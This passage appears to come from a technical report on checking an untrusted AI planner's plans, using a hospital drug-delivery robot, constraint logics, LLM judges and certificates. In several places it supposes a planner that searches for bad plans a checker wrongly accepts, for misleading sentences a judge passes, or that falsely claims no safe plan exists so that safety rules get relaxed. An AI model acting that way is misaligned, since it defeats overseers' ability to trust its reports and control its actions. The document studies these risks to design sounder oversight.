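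These results are now out of date. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-5 could tell if plans from PlanBench, a widely used set of planning tests, were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and GPT-5 99.6%. GPT-5 did slightly worse, at 95.9%, when it first had to translate the plan into a formal model for a conventional program to check, and this method gave no verdict on 6.9% of plans. Newer models may well do better still.

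Ramani and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-5 accepted about one invalid plan in 200. That rate would be excellent if the planner submitted one plan per task and its errors were unintentional, but it is less good if an untrusted planner can keep trying. A sound validator would reject all of 200 invalid plans, whereas a checker with an independent 0.5% chance of accepting each one would have a 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of accepting at least one.

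The independence assumed in that calculation is also doubtful. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined an automatic checker that marked a small language model's answers to about 25,000 questions, with eight answers per question. The checker's errors clustered so strongly by question that eight answers carried only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. A checker with a low average error rate can therefore still be wrong nearly every time on a few tasks.

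Household tasks are a harder test because the errors are less clear-cut. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) used 100 recordings of people directing a simulated household robot. A judge model looked for unnecessary, contradictory and missing steps, and a second model edited the plan in response. The paper reports up to 90% recall (the share of errors marked by hand that the judge also flagged) and 100% precision (the share of the judge's flags that matched errors marked by hand).

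Those two figures come from different judges. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 90% recall with 80% precision. DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision but found only 62% to 68% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 had the best balance, with 89% recall and 99% precision. Recall matters more for oversight because a missed error is a false acceptance, and even o4-mini, which had the highest recall, missed one error in ten. Many of the errors were merely wasteful, such as picking up an object long before using it, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a judge would miss a dangerous step.

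*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., October 2026) reported that adding a critic to a language-model agent did not improve its results. The systems also recognised fewer than 10% of the unsolvable tasks as unsolvable. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old model, so these findings do not contradict the results for GPT-5.

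### Why learned checkers can fail on long plans

*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines when a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, can learn from short plans to check long ones. This depends on whether the network can use counting to determine which facts are true.

In the hospital domain, for example, the robot can lock the ward door only when it is unlocked and unlock it only when it is locked, so the two actions alternate. The network can start from 1 for a locked door, add 1 for every "lock" and subtract 1 for every "unlock". The total is 1 if the door is locked and 0 if it isn't, however long the plan. If the domain also allowed locking a door that is already locked, with no effect, this method would fail. After "unlock, lock, lock, unlock", the total would be 1 but the door would be unlocked. The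 network would instead have to find the last action that affected the door, which is much harder for transformers to learn in a way that works for plans of any length.

Sarrof and colleagues proved that transformers can learn to check long plans if every effect changes something, or if actions never make a fact false. They also proved that this fails in some other domains. They then trained small networks on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Accuracy stayed high where the theory predicted it would and fell where pointless actions were possible. In a puzzle where pressing a light also switches its neighbours, the networks did no better than chance on the usual formulation but succeeded when each combination of lights had its own action.

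About 70% of the domains in one part of the 2023 planning competition are of the easy kind. The networks also had to give a verdict immediately, whereas a frontier model can write down the state after every step, which is roughly what a validator does. So the theory doesn't show that frontier models must fail on long plans, but it does show that their good scores on short plans are weak evidence about long ones. This concern doesn't apply to a simulator, because it applies the same rule at every step.

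*GNNVerifier*, by Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), checks plans for using software tools. It represents each plan as a graph, with tool calls as points and arrows showing which call depends on which. A graph neural network scores the whole plan for plausibility and marks risky calls and dependencies. If the score is too low, a language model may edit the risky parts.

Real collections of plans rarely include labelled mistakes, so Hao and colleagues created some by damaging correct plans. They swapped a tool for a similar one or removed steps, and kept only the damaged plans where each tool's output still suited the next tool's input. In one set of AI-related tasks, the share of GPT-4o's plans that exactly matched the reference plan rose from 34.2% to 43.8%. Asking GPT-4o to refine its own plans lowered the share to 31.2%.

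This is a useful improvement, but more than half the plans still differed from the reference. Some of those may have been good alternatives. A plausibility score measures resemblance to known good plans, and the network learned about bad plans only from artificially damaged ones. A capable planner could make mistakes that look nothing like that damage.

### What independence means

A checker is independent of a planner if its errors are unrelated to the planner's. Suppose each gets 10% of tasks wrong. If they are independent, a wrong plan gets through on 1% of tasks. If they fail on the same tasks because both rely on the same false assumption, a wrong plan gets through on 10% of tasks. The checker then catches none of the planner's errors, even though its error rate over all tasks is still 10%.

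Language models share errors, and a model is most likely to miss an error when it checks its own answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was.

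*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more often an answer was right if the checker had accepted it. The gain was largest when the checker came from a different family of models, such as Qwen checking Llama, and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. The gain from self-checking was small partly because newer models already check their work while answering. Qwen3 did so in 96% of its answers.

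Using a different model helps, but it does not make errors unrelated, because two companies may train their models on much the same text. *Hard2Verify* (2025) also found that, when checking steps in difficult mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching its own errors. A weaker learned checker overseeing a strong planner may therefore get worse at catching errors as the planner improves.

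A simple validator isn't necessarily independent either. It may use the same library as the planner to read PDDL files, and a bug in that library could make both misread the same line. PastaLean's validator guards against this by importing no code from the program it checks. It even has its own rewritten versions of three small helper functions.

Another easy precaution is to run several validators and accept a plan only if they all accept it. Abdulaziz and Lammich found different faults in VAL and INVAL, so INVAL would probably have rejected the plans that VAL wrongly accepted because of its error in handling names. But two validators that implement the same wrong reading of an ambiguous part of PDDL would still agree.

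Even if the planner's and checker's errors were independent when measured, they begin to coincide once the planner searches for plans the checker will approve, because that search favors bad plans that the checker wrongly accepts. The main advantage of proving the checker sound is that no such plans exist for the planner to find.

The proof offers no such protection against errors in the domain model. If somebody forgets to enter locked(pharmacy-door), the planner and the proved validator read the same incomplete file and make the same error. To catch it, the checker would need another source of information about the door, such as a sensor or a domain model written by somebody else.

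## What constraint languages can and cannot express

The hospital robot's five-step plan is valid even though it leaves the ward door unlocked. To forbid that, the hospital must write a rule in a constraint language. These languages range from plain conditions on a single state to logics with clocks, numbers and probabilities. Richer languages can express more of what a hospital wants, but their rules are harder to read and sometimes much harder to check.

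### Conditions on a single state

The simplest rules are conditions on a single state, like goals and preconditions. The hospital can make the robot relock the door by extending the goal, where ∧ means "and":

```
at(drug, ward) ∧ locked(ward-door)
```

The validator now looks up two facts instead of one. The five-step plan fails, and a six-step plan that ends with lock(ward-door, ward) passes.

The new goal constrains only the final state. The six-step plan puts the drug down before locking the door, so the drug is briefly unattended in an unlocked ward, and the goal cannot rule that out.

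### PDDL3 and the whole trace

The trace of a plan is the sequence of states and actions that results from carrying it out. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, extended PDDL with conditions on all the states in a trace. These are four of their operators, where φ and ψ stand for any conditions on a single state:

- (always φ): φ is true in every state.
- (sometime φ): φ is true in at least one state.
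- (at-most-once φ): the states in which φ is true form at most one unbroken stretch.
- (sometime-before φ ψ): whenever φ is true, ψ was true in some strictly earlier state.

The hospital can now require the door to be locked whenever the robot isn't holding the drug:

```
(always (or (locked ward-door) (holding drug)))
```

The six-step plan breaks this rule after the robot puts down the drug. Swapping the last two steps fixes the plan, because the robot then locks the door with the drug still in its gripper. The validator needs only one pass through the states to check the rule.

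The exact definitions matter. The constraint (at-most-once (at robot ward)) lets the robot stay in the ward for ten steps but forbids a second visit. The constraint (sometime-before (at robot ward) (locked ward-door)) has no effect here, because the door is locked in the initial state, which counts as "before" for the rest of the plan.

PDDL3 also has preferences, which are constraints that a valid plan may break in exchange for a penalty. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) gives an example in which one plan breaks preferences with weights of 10 and 1, and another breaks preferences with weights of 5 and 1. The second plan has the better score because its total penalty is lower, 6 against 11, but both plans are valid. A validator will therefore never reject a plan for breaking a safety rule written as a preference.

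Researchers now use PDDL3 constraints to test language models. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra et al., 2025) describes a task in which an agent must reach a red ball in a small grid of rooms. Three constraints, including one that the green door must always stay locked, lengthen the shortest plan from 4 actions to 14. Models of the time, including GPT-5, did worse as the number of constraints grew.

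To check the answers, Mantenoglou and colleagues first translate each task into an equivalent one without constraints, then run an ordinary validator. For the hospital's rule, such a translation could add a fact called "broken", which becomes true if the door is ever unlocked while the robot's gripper is empty, and set a goal that "broken" is false. This keeps the validator simple, but the translation program must also be trusted.

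PDDL3 does not allow one operator inside another, so it cannot express some ordinary rules. An example is the rule that, after each visit to the ward, a robot must lock the ward door before it next enters the pharmacy. A sometime-before constraint is too weak for this, because locking the door on Monday's trip would also satisfy it on Tuesday's. PDDL3 constraints can also mention only states, not actions. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* describes an extension that constrains actions instead.

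### LTLf, worked by hand

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, was originally a language for specifying programs that may run forever. LTLf is the version for finite traces, which De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) analyse in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. It has these operators, which can be nested freely:

- ○φ: there is a next state, and φ is true in it.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ"): ψ is true now or in some later state, and φ is true in every state before that.
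- ◇φ ("eventually"): φ is true now or in some later state.
- □φ ("always"): φ is true now and in every later state.

Let W mean that the robot is in the ward, P that it is in the pharmacy and L that the ward door is locked. The rule about locking the door before returning to the pharmacy is then as follows, with ¬ for "not" and → for "if ... then":

```
□(W → (¬P U L))
```

Suppose the robot delivers the drug and goes straight back to the pharmacy without locking the door. The checker fills in a table from the bottom row up, using the rule that φ U ψ is true in a state if ψ is true there, or if φ is true there and φ U ψ is true in the next state.

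| State | Robot's room | Ward door | ¬P U L | W → (¬P U L) | □(W → (¬P U L)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pharmacy | locked | true | true | false |
| 1 | pharmacy | locked | true | true | false |
| 2 | corridor | locked | true | true | false |
| 3 | corridor | unlocked | false | true | false |
| 4 | ward | unlocked | false | false | false |
| 5 | ward | unlocked | false | false | false |
| 6 | corridor | unlocked | false | true | true |
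| 7 | pharmacy | unlocked | false | true | true |

In state 7 the door is unlocked and no later state exists, so ¬P U L is false. In state 6 the robot is outside the pharmacy, but ¬P U L is false in the next state, so it is false here too. It is false in states 3 to 5 for the same reason. In state 2 the door is locked, so ¬P U L is true. The next column is false only in states 4 and 5, where the robot is in the ward. The last column is false in state 0, so the checker rejects the plan. If the robot locked the door from the corridor after state 6, ¬P U L would be true in every state and the plan would pass.

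Kuhtz and Finkbeiner (2012), in *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds*, note that working backwards takes constant time per entry, so the total time is roughly proportional to the size of the formula times the number of states. Bundala and Ouaknine (2013), in *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking*, show that checking remains efficient if the operators have deadlines, such as "eventually within 30 seconds".

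In a richer language such as LTLf, finding a trace that satisfies a formula is still much harder than checking one. De Giacomo and Vardi show that deciding whether such a trace exists is PSPACE-complete, partly by translating STRIPS planning into LTLf.

Some formulas change their meaning on a finite trace. On an infinite trace, □◇L means that the door is locked infinitely often. On a finite trace, it means that the door is locked in the last state, because "eventually locked" must hold there too and no later states exist. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that ◇□L, which normally means "from some point on, always locked", also means this on a finite trace.

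LTLf also cannot count steps in twos, so it cannot express the rule "report your position on every second step, and in between if you like". De Giacomo and Vardi's extension, LDLf, can express this rule because it adds repeating patterns like those in regular expressions. Deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete in LDLf, as it is in LTLf.

### Numbers with a margin

Signal temporal logic, or STL, applies the same operators to quantities that vary over time. A rule that the drug must stay at or below 8 °C for the ten minutes of a delivery is:

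```
□[0,600] (temperature ≤ 8)
```

STL can give a number as well as a verdict. In *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013) define the margin of "temperature ≤ 8" at any moment as 8 minus the temperature. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of two margins. If the drug's temperature peaks at 7.5 °C, the margin of "always temperature ≤ 8" is 0.5.

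A trace satisfies the rule if its margin is positive and breaks it if the margin is negative. Donzé and colleagues also prove that if the margin is 0.5, any trace that always stays less than 0.5 away from the predicted one satisfies the rule too. When the domain model is only roughly right, the margin therefore shows how far off its temperatures can be without changing the verdict. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of points in the signal, but it assumes straight lines between those points, so it can miss a brief spike, just as a simulation with fixed steps can miss a collision.

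Margins in different units don't combine well. If the robot must also come within a metre of the patient's bed and does so with 0.3 metres to spare, the combined margin is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.3, even though one is a temperature and the other a distance. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, suggest first dividing each quantity by its normal operating range.

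STL cannot store a value for later comparison, so it cannot express the rule that after the robot opens its cool box, the temperature must return to what it was before. Chalupa and colleagues use a richer logic in which a formula can name a value and refer to it later. In their example, a signal must settle within 0.5 of some value, which the formula does not specify, no later than 10 time units after a switch turns on, and stay there for 8 units. In one case, the signal ranges from 1.75 to 3.0 during the 8-unit stretch in which it varies least. The best choice of value is the midpoint, 2.375, but the signal still differs from it by as much as 0.625. This exceeds the 0.5 limit, so the margin is −0.125 and the rule fails.

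### Rules that connect different actions

A hospital would want the robot to give a patient only those drugs that a doctor prescribed for that patient in the past 24 hours. This rule connects two actions that must involve the same drug and the same patient. In metric first-order temporal logic, with ∀ for "every", ∃ for "some" and ◆ for "now or earlier", it is:

```
□ ∀drug, patient (give(drug, patient) →
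    ◆[0,24h] ∃doctor prescribe(doctor, drug, patient))
```

PDDL3 also has "every" and "some", but they cover only the objects in the task file. First-order temporal logic can also handle values that nobody listed in advance, such as a dose or a phone number.

*Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (2022) uses such rules for a data centre. One rule allows access to a data item only if the centre collected it at least 360 hours earlier, and another only if the centre collected or updated it within the past 168 hours. If the centre collects an item at hour 0 and reads it at hour 361 without updating it in between, the trace satisfies the first rule but breaks the second.

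*Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies first-order rules to teams of language-model agents. One rule masks patients' phone numbers in messages to a supervisor. Another requires an agent to query the patient database within the hour before it contacts patients. The agents may send each other only messages with fixed fields, so that a program can read each value. In tests on healthcare, supply-chain and travel tasks, Maris reduced the success rate of attacks to 0% and added about 5% to the running time.

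Checking becomes harder because the checker may have to try many combinations of objects. A rule with three nested quantifiers over 1,000 objects can involve a billion combinations per state. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) shows that checking a finished trace against rules of this kind is PSPACE-complete. The difficulty comes mainly from complicated rules, so a short rule like the one about prescriptions is still practical to check. The paper's quantifiers cover only objects that appear in the trace, which keeps the search finite but excludes rules like one about every phone number that isn't in the contact list.

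Some constraints depend on where a value came from. For example, a robot may be forbidden to send out anything copied from a patient's record. An agent could copy a diagnosis into a note, the note into a summary and the summary into a message. A formula can cover two or three copies, but covering any number requires a definition that refers to itself, such as "a value is tainted if it comes from the record or from a tainted value". According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for detecting intrusions, the standard logic does not allow such definitions, but an extension of VeriMon, a formally verified monitor, does. The domain model can also track copies if every copying action marks the copy as tainted when its source is, using a fact such as tainted(note).

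### Probability bounds

Real doors jam, so a hospital may prefer to ask for a high probability of delivery. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of ways to check agents' plans, include probabilistic computation tree logic among the languages for safety rules. One formula in that language is:

```
P≥0.99 [◇ at(drug, ward)]
```

A single trace cannot show whether a plan delivers the drug with at least 99% probability, because the drug either arrives in that trace or doesn't. The checker needs a domain model with probabilities or a large sample of simulated runs. If each of the robot's five actions works with probability 0.998, independently of the others, the plan works with probability 0.998⁵, or just over 0.99. With sampling, 299 successful runs in a row would be good evidence, since a plan that failed 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance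 of producing them. Either way, the result depends on the probabilities someone put into the model or simulator.

A bound of this kind compares a probability with a fixed number, so it cannot express a rule that compares two probabilities with each other, such as the requirement that a late delivery be equally likely whatever the patient's diagnosis.

| Language | Rule for the robot | Cost of checking one finished trace | A rule it cannot express |
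|---|---|---|---|
| Single-state conditions | The door is locked at the end | One look-up per fact | The door is locked whenever the robot isn't holding the drug |
| PDDL3 | The door is locked whenever the robot isn't holding the drug | One pass through the states | After each ward visit, lock the door before the next pharmacy visit |
| LTLf | After each ward visit, lock the door before the next pharmacy visit | Formula size × number of states | Report on every second step |
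| STL | The drug stays at or below 8 °C | Proportional to the number of points | Return to the earlier temperature |
| First-order temporal logic | Give only drugs prescribed for that patient in the past 24 hours | Rises steeply with nested quantifiers | Send nothing copied from a record, through any number of copies |
| Probability bounds | The drug arrives with probability at least 0.99 | One trace is not enough | Delay is equally likely whatever the diagnosis |

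### Safety, liveness and the end of the plan

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the robot putting the drug down while the door is unlocked. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the robot locking the door. A run that might still continue has not yet violated a liveness property, because the good event could still happen.

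Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies exactly which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a single run and halting it. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result as saying that only safety properties can be enforced this way. Such a monitor can stop the robot just before it puts the drug down in an unlocked ward, but it can't make the robot lock the door, since halting the robot would leave the door unlocked. A monitor that could also insert actions, such as locking the door, could enforce some rules that require an action.

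A validator has the whole plan, so it can reject one that never locks the door. De Giacomo and Vardi remark that "liveness" isn't quite the right word for "eventually" on a finite trace, because no finite run can settle a liveness property in the strict sense.

Bauer and colleagues show that a finished trace is also easier to check than one still in progress. If *a* has been true in every state so far and *b* in none, "*a* until *b*" is false for the trace, but one more state with *b* would make it true. To give final verdicts, a monitor must therefore consider every possible continuation. For LTL, this problem is PSPACE-complete, whereas checking a finished trace takes time proportional to the length of the formula times the length of the trace. For first-order rules, the monitoring problem is undecidable, so no program can solve it in every case.

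The validator's advantage lasts only if the robot finishes the plan. If a nurse presses the stop button after the robot puts down the drug, the door stays unlocked even though the accepted plan included a step to lock it. Where possible, it is therefore better to replace a requirement to act later with a prohibition that applies now, such as the PDDL3 rule that the door must be locked unless the robot is holding the drug. A monitor can enforce this rule at every step.

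### Rules that need two runs

Suppose the robot's behaviour must not reveal a patient's diagnosis to visitors in the corridor. The planner has the robot lock the ward door behind it when the patient is infectious, but otherwise leave the door unlocked until it leaves. Each run is harmless on its own and may satisfy every constraint, but a visitor who knows the pattern can find out whether the patient is infectious by trying the door handle while the robot is inside.

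The difference between the runs reveals the diagnosis. The hospital needs a rule that any two runs differing only in the diagnosis must look the same from the corridor. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call rules about a set of runs as a whole hyperproperties. Rules about a single trace together define a set of acceptable traces, and the validator checks whether the plan's trace is in that set. No such set can express the secrecy rule, because whether a run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system could produce.

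Besides secrecy, Clarkson and Schneider mention service agreements, such as a promise that deliveries will take ten minutes on average. A single 15-minute delivery neither keeps nor breaks that promise.

A validator can still test the secrecy rule if it has more than one run to compare. If the plan has a branch for each diagnosis, the validator can simulate two branches and compare what is visible from the corridor. If the planner submits a single plan after reading the patient's record, the hospital has to change the diagnosis in the record, ask for another plan and compare the two. Covering 200 possible diagnoses requires 200 plans. It may be simpler to keep the diagnosis from the planner, though then the planner can't take precautions against infection.

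Rules about what is possible, such as a requirement that a nurse be able to stop the hospital's robot at any time, raise a similar difficulty. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that logics of this type describe only what happens in a run, so they cannot express that an action is available. If nobody presses the stop button during a run, the trace doesn't show whether it would have worked.

### How much language to use

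The best argument for richer languages is that some ordinary rules can't be expressed without them. Cui and colleagues chose first-order temporal logic because European privacy law includes conditions such as consent before use and limits on which details an organisation may share. A less expressive language could only approximate these rules, so the validator would either block useful plans or let bad ones through. Some extra expressive power also adds little computational difficulty. In *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, Smith and Vardi (2025) describe a logic that can express rules like "every second step" and show that it is no harder than LTL by the usual measure of complexity.

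The best argument for small languages is that people have to read the rules. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner give the example "*b* is always preceded by *a*", which in LTL without operators for the past becomes:

```
□¬(¬a U (b ∧ ¬a))
```

Few hospital managers could confirm that this is what they meant. Gerevini and Long left nesting out of PDDL3 partly to make the language more accessible to teams in a planning competition. A larger language also needs a larger checker and leaves more room for bugs and for disputes about meaning.

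Better tools weaken the argument about bugs. *SoK* describes WhyMon, a monitor for first-order rules that produces a proof with each verdict. A smaller program, verified in Isabelle, then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust WhyMon itself. Readability seems the more serious concern, because a proof that a trace satisfies a formula doesn't help someone who has misread the formula.

The two arguments are partly compatible. Gerevini and Long show that at-most-once and several other PDDL3 operators are abbreviations for longer temporal formulas. A hospital could let its staff write rules only with a few named patterns like these, while the checker handles the full logic. Operators for the past would be good candidates because they make "preceded by" easy to write. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and colleagues, 2020) also shows that rules written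 entirely in the past tense can take exponentially less computation to turn into the simple state machines that many planners and monitors use.

### Rules the model has no words for

Whichever logic a constraint is written in, it can only refer to what the domain model represents. Gerevini and Long define PDDL3 constraints over "the predicates of the planning problem", and the other languages likewise can combine basic facts and measurements in new ways but cannot add new ones. The hospital model's predicates cover only locations, doors and what the robot is holding, so no combination of them can express "do not mislead the patient".

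The hospital can only write a stand-in for the rule it wants. It might add an action for speaking and allow the robot to use only sentences from an approved list. The validator can check that exactly, but the list might include "The doctor will see you shortly", which is misleading if the doctor has gone home. The rule would also stop the robot from honestly answering an unexpected question.

"Use reasonable force" has the same problem, even though force is easy to measure. Suppose the hospital limits the robot's grip to 80 newtons when it helps patients to stand. STL would give a precise margin between the grip and that limit, but it can't determine whether the limit is reasonable, because that depends on the patient and the situation. A grip of 80 newtons might bruise a frail patient's wrist and might be too weak to hold a heavy patient who is falling.

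Adding a predicate called misleading(sentence, patient) doesn't solve the problem, because something still has to determine when it is true. A written definition would be another approximation of what misleads a patient. A language model could judge each sentence instead, but its errors would then become part of the trusted base, and a capable planner could search for misleading sentences that the judge accepts.

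Even a clearly defined rule can rely on a proxy for the information it is meant to protect. The rule in Maris that hides phone numbers from the supervisor applies to the field called "phone", so it would not mask a patient's number if an agent put it in the first-name field.

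## Plans that are hard to check, and certificates that make checking easy again

The hospital robot's plan was easy to check because it was a plain list of actions with a known starting state, and the validator only had to confirm that the plan reached the goal and broke no rules. When the plan or the claim about it is more complicated, checking can become as hard as planning, or harder. The planner can often make checking easy again by supplying evidence.

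### Plans that must follow an approved procedure

A hospital may care how the robot reaches a goal as well as whether it does. To supply a controlled drug, for example, the robot might have to check the prescription, fetch the drug, get a nurse's countersignature and hand the drug over. A hierarchical task network (HTN) describes such procedures using compound tasks, such as "supply drug", and methods, the permitted ways of breaking a compound task into smaller ones. A plan is valid only if the robot can carry out the plan's actions and some series of methods produces exactly those actions.

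If the robot serves six patients on one trip, the plan may mix the steps of six procedures. The checker then has to work out which steps belong to which procedure, so that it doesn't count one countersignature twice. Behnke, Höller and Biundo proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (2015) that checking hierarchical plans is NP-complete, even if the actions have no preconditions or effects and are therefore trivial to simulate.

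Their proof turns a puzzle about graphs into a plan. In their example, six lines connect five points, called a, b, c, d and g, and the puzzle is to find three points that touch every line. The matching plan has 30 steps, six for each point. Three kinds of task can produce these steps:

- Each of six "line" tasks becomes one step for either end of its line.
- Each of two "exclusion" tasks becomes all six steps of a single point.
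- Each of the remaining filler tasks becomes any one step.

The exclusion tasks use up all the steps of two points, so the line tasks have to use the steps of the other three. A permitted breakdown therefore exists exactly when three points together touch every line, as b, d and g do here. A checker that could quickly validate every such plan could also quickly solve every such puzzle, and nobody knows how to do that.

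According to *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024), checking stays NP-hard even for some very simple patterns of ordering rules. Checking becomes easy if every method lists its tasks in a fixed order, because the checker can then analyse the plan much as a compiler analyses a program. But if a hospital wrote its procedures this way, the robot could no longer mix the steps of several deliveries.

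### Unknown starting states

The validator treated the pharmacy door as unlocked because nobody had recorded it as locked. A safer approach is to mark such facts as unknown and require a plan that works either way. Researchers call this conformant planning.

In the hospital's domain model, this barely makes checking harder. The checker labels every fact true, false or unknown, and rejects any action whose precondition isn't certain to be met. The labels are exact because each action has the same effects in every state.

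Labels on facts are no longer exact if an action's effects depend on the state. *Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning* (Fang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that starts somewhere in a 5 × 5 grid and has to reach the centre without sensing where it is. Moving against a wall does nothing, so four moves left and four up take the robot to the top left corner from any square. Two moves right and two down then take it to the centre. A checker that only labelled facts would reject this plan. The effect of the first move depends on the robot's unknown column, so every column would stay labelled "unknown".

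Simulating the plan from all 25 squares would show whether it works, but the number of starting states doubles with every unknown yes-or-no fact. With 20 such facts there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 starting states. A checker that simulated a thousand per second would need about 17 minutes for 20 unknown facts and about 35 years for 40. The checker can ignore any fact that is irrelevant to the plan, its goal and its constraints, so if only 3 of the 20 matter, 8 simulations are enough.

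Testing a random sample is risky when the planner is untrusted. A plan might fail from just one of the 1,048,576 starting states, and a test of 1,000 of them would miss that state 99.9% of the time.

Fang and colleagues avoid listing the states by writing a logical formula that can be made true if the plan fails from some possible starting state. They then run a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a formula true. If no such way exists, the plan is valid. With this and other changes, their planner solved 989 of 1,179 test tasks, compared with 784 for the best rival. But a SAT solver can take very long on some formulas, and it is a complicated program to add to the trusted base.

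A single starting state from which a plan fails proves that the plan is bad, and anyone can confirm the failure with one simulation. An overseer needs proof that a good plan works from every starting state, but there is no known way to make that proof equally short.

### Plans that branch

A robot that can look at a door may follow a plan with branches, such as "if the ward door is locked, go through the kitchen". Each yes-or-no observation can double the number of possible runs. If the planner writes out every branch separately, the plan grows too, and following every branch takes little more work than reading the plan. But if the branches rejoin after each observation, a plan with 30 observations in a row can fit on a page and have more than a billion possible runs.

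Lang and Zanuttini (2012), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, study plans that branch on what the robot can infer. Suppose a robot tests whether two doors are in the same state and, if they aren't, switches the lock on one of them. It then tests whether both are locked. Whatever the answer, the robot can infer the state of each door, although it never tested either door separately. These programs can be exponentially shorter than ordinary branching plans, but they are harder to check:

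| Type of plan | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|
| Ordinary branching plan, no loops | in coNP |
| Knowledge-based program, no loops | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Knowledge-based program with loops | EXPSPACE-complete |

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof, such as one run in which the plan fails. Π₂ᵖ is harder because the checker must consider every series of observations and, for each one, solve a logical problem to determine what the robot can infer. EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory, is known to be larger than PSPACE, so checking a knowledge-based program with loops is provably harder than finding a classical plan. If the program involves *n* facts, the only general limit on how many times a loop repeats before it stops is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is more than four billion for five facts.

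A hospital can refuse plans in such a compact form. The planner would then have to write out a longer plan that is easier to check, if one of manageable length exists.

### Claims about plans that do not exist

A validator can confirm that a plan works by simulating it, but this doesn't show that the plan is optimal. If the planner reports that no plan exists, the validator has nothing to simulate. Both kinds of claim matter for oversight because an untrusted planner might falsely report that no plan satisfies the safety rules, to get people to relax one, or present a wasteful plan as optimal.

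Checking a claim that a planning task has no solution is PSPACE-complete in general, which makes it as hard as planning. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) mentions a planning competition for tasks with no solution. The competition's organisers could not verify a report of "no plan", so they discouraged guessing with a rule that disqualified a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly called a task unsolvable.

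### Making the planner supply the evidence

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a general remedy. Suppose a computer's owner wants to run an untrusted programmer's code inside the operating system, where a bad memory access could do serious damage. The owner publishes a safety policy, for example that programs may use only their own memory, and the programmer attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. The owner's software works out from the program itself what needs proving, and a small checker confirms that the attached proof proves it.

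Finding such a proof can take ingenuity, especially for a loop, where the author has to identify a condition that stays true on every pass, but checking the proof is routine. The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the program or the proof. If somebody tampers with either one, the checker rejects the program unless the proof still shows that it is safe.

A planner can likewise submit a certificate with its plan. For a hierarchical plan, the certificate is a complete record of which method replaced which task and which steps resulted. Behnke and colleagues' bound implies that a 30-step plan in a domain with 10 compound tasks needs at most 330 rounds of replacement, so the record is short. Behnke and colleagues also show that checking can stay NP-complete when the checker gets only partial information about the breakdown, so the record has to be complete.

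For the robot in the grid, the planner can add a note after each move listing the robot's possible positions. After the first move left, the robot is in column 4 or lower, after the second it is in column 3 or lower, and so on. The checker confirms that each note follows from the previous one and that the last note leaves the centre as the only possible position. In a grid of 1,001 × 1,001 squares, this takes 3,000 small checks instead of more than a million simulations.

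### A certificate that no plan exists

Eriksson and colleagues use a similar idea to prove that a task has no solution. Their inductive certificate is a set of states with three properties:

1. It contains the initial state.
2. It contains no goal state.
3. It is closed under every action, meaning that no action leads from a state in the set to a state outside it.

The robot starts inside the set and can't leave it, so it never reaches the goal.

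Suppose the hospital doesn't let its robot unlock doors. The domain model then has four actions, and the goal is still to get the drug to the ward. The planner reports that this is impossible and asks for permission to unlock doors. As evidence, it submits the set of all states that satisfy this formula:

```
locked(ward-door) ∧ ¬at(robot, ward) ∧ ¬at(drug, ward)
```

The initial state satisfies the formula, because the ward door is locked and both the robot and the drug are in the pharmacy. No goal state does, because the goal is at(drug, ward). The checker then tests each action:

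| Action | Why the new state is still in the set |
|---|---|
| pick-up | The drug goes from a room into the robot's gripper |
| put-down | The drug ends up in the robot's room, which isn't the ward |
| lock | It can't unlock the ward door |
| move | The only door into the ward is locked |

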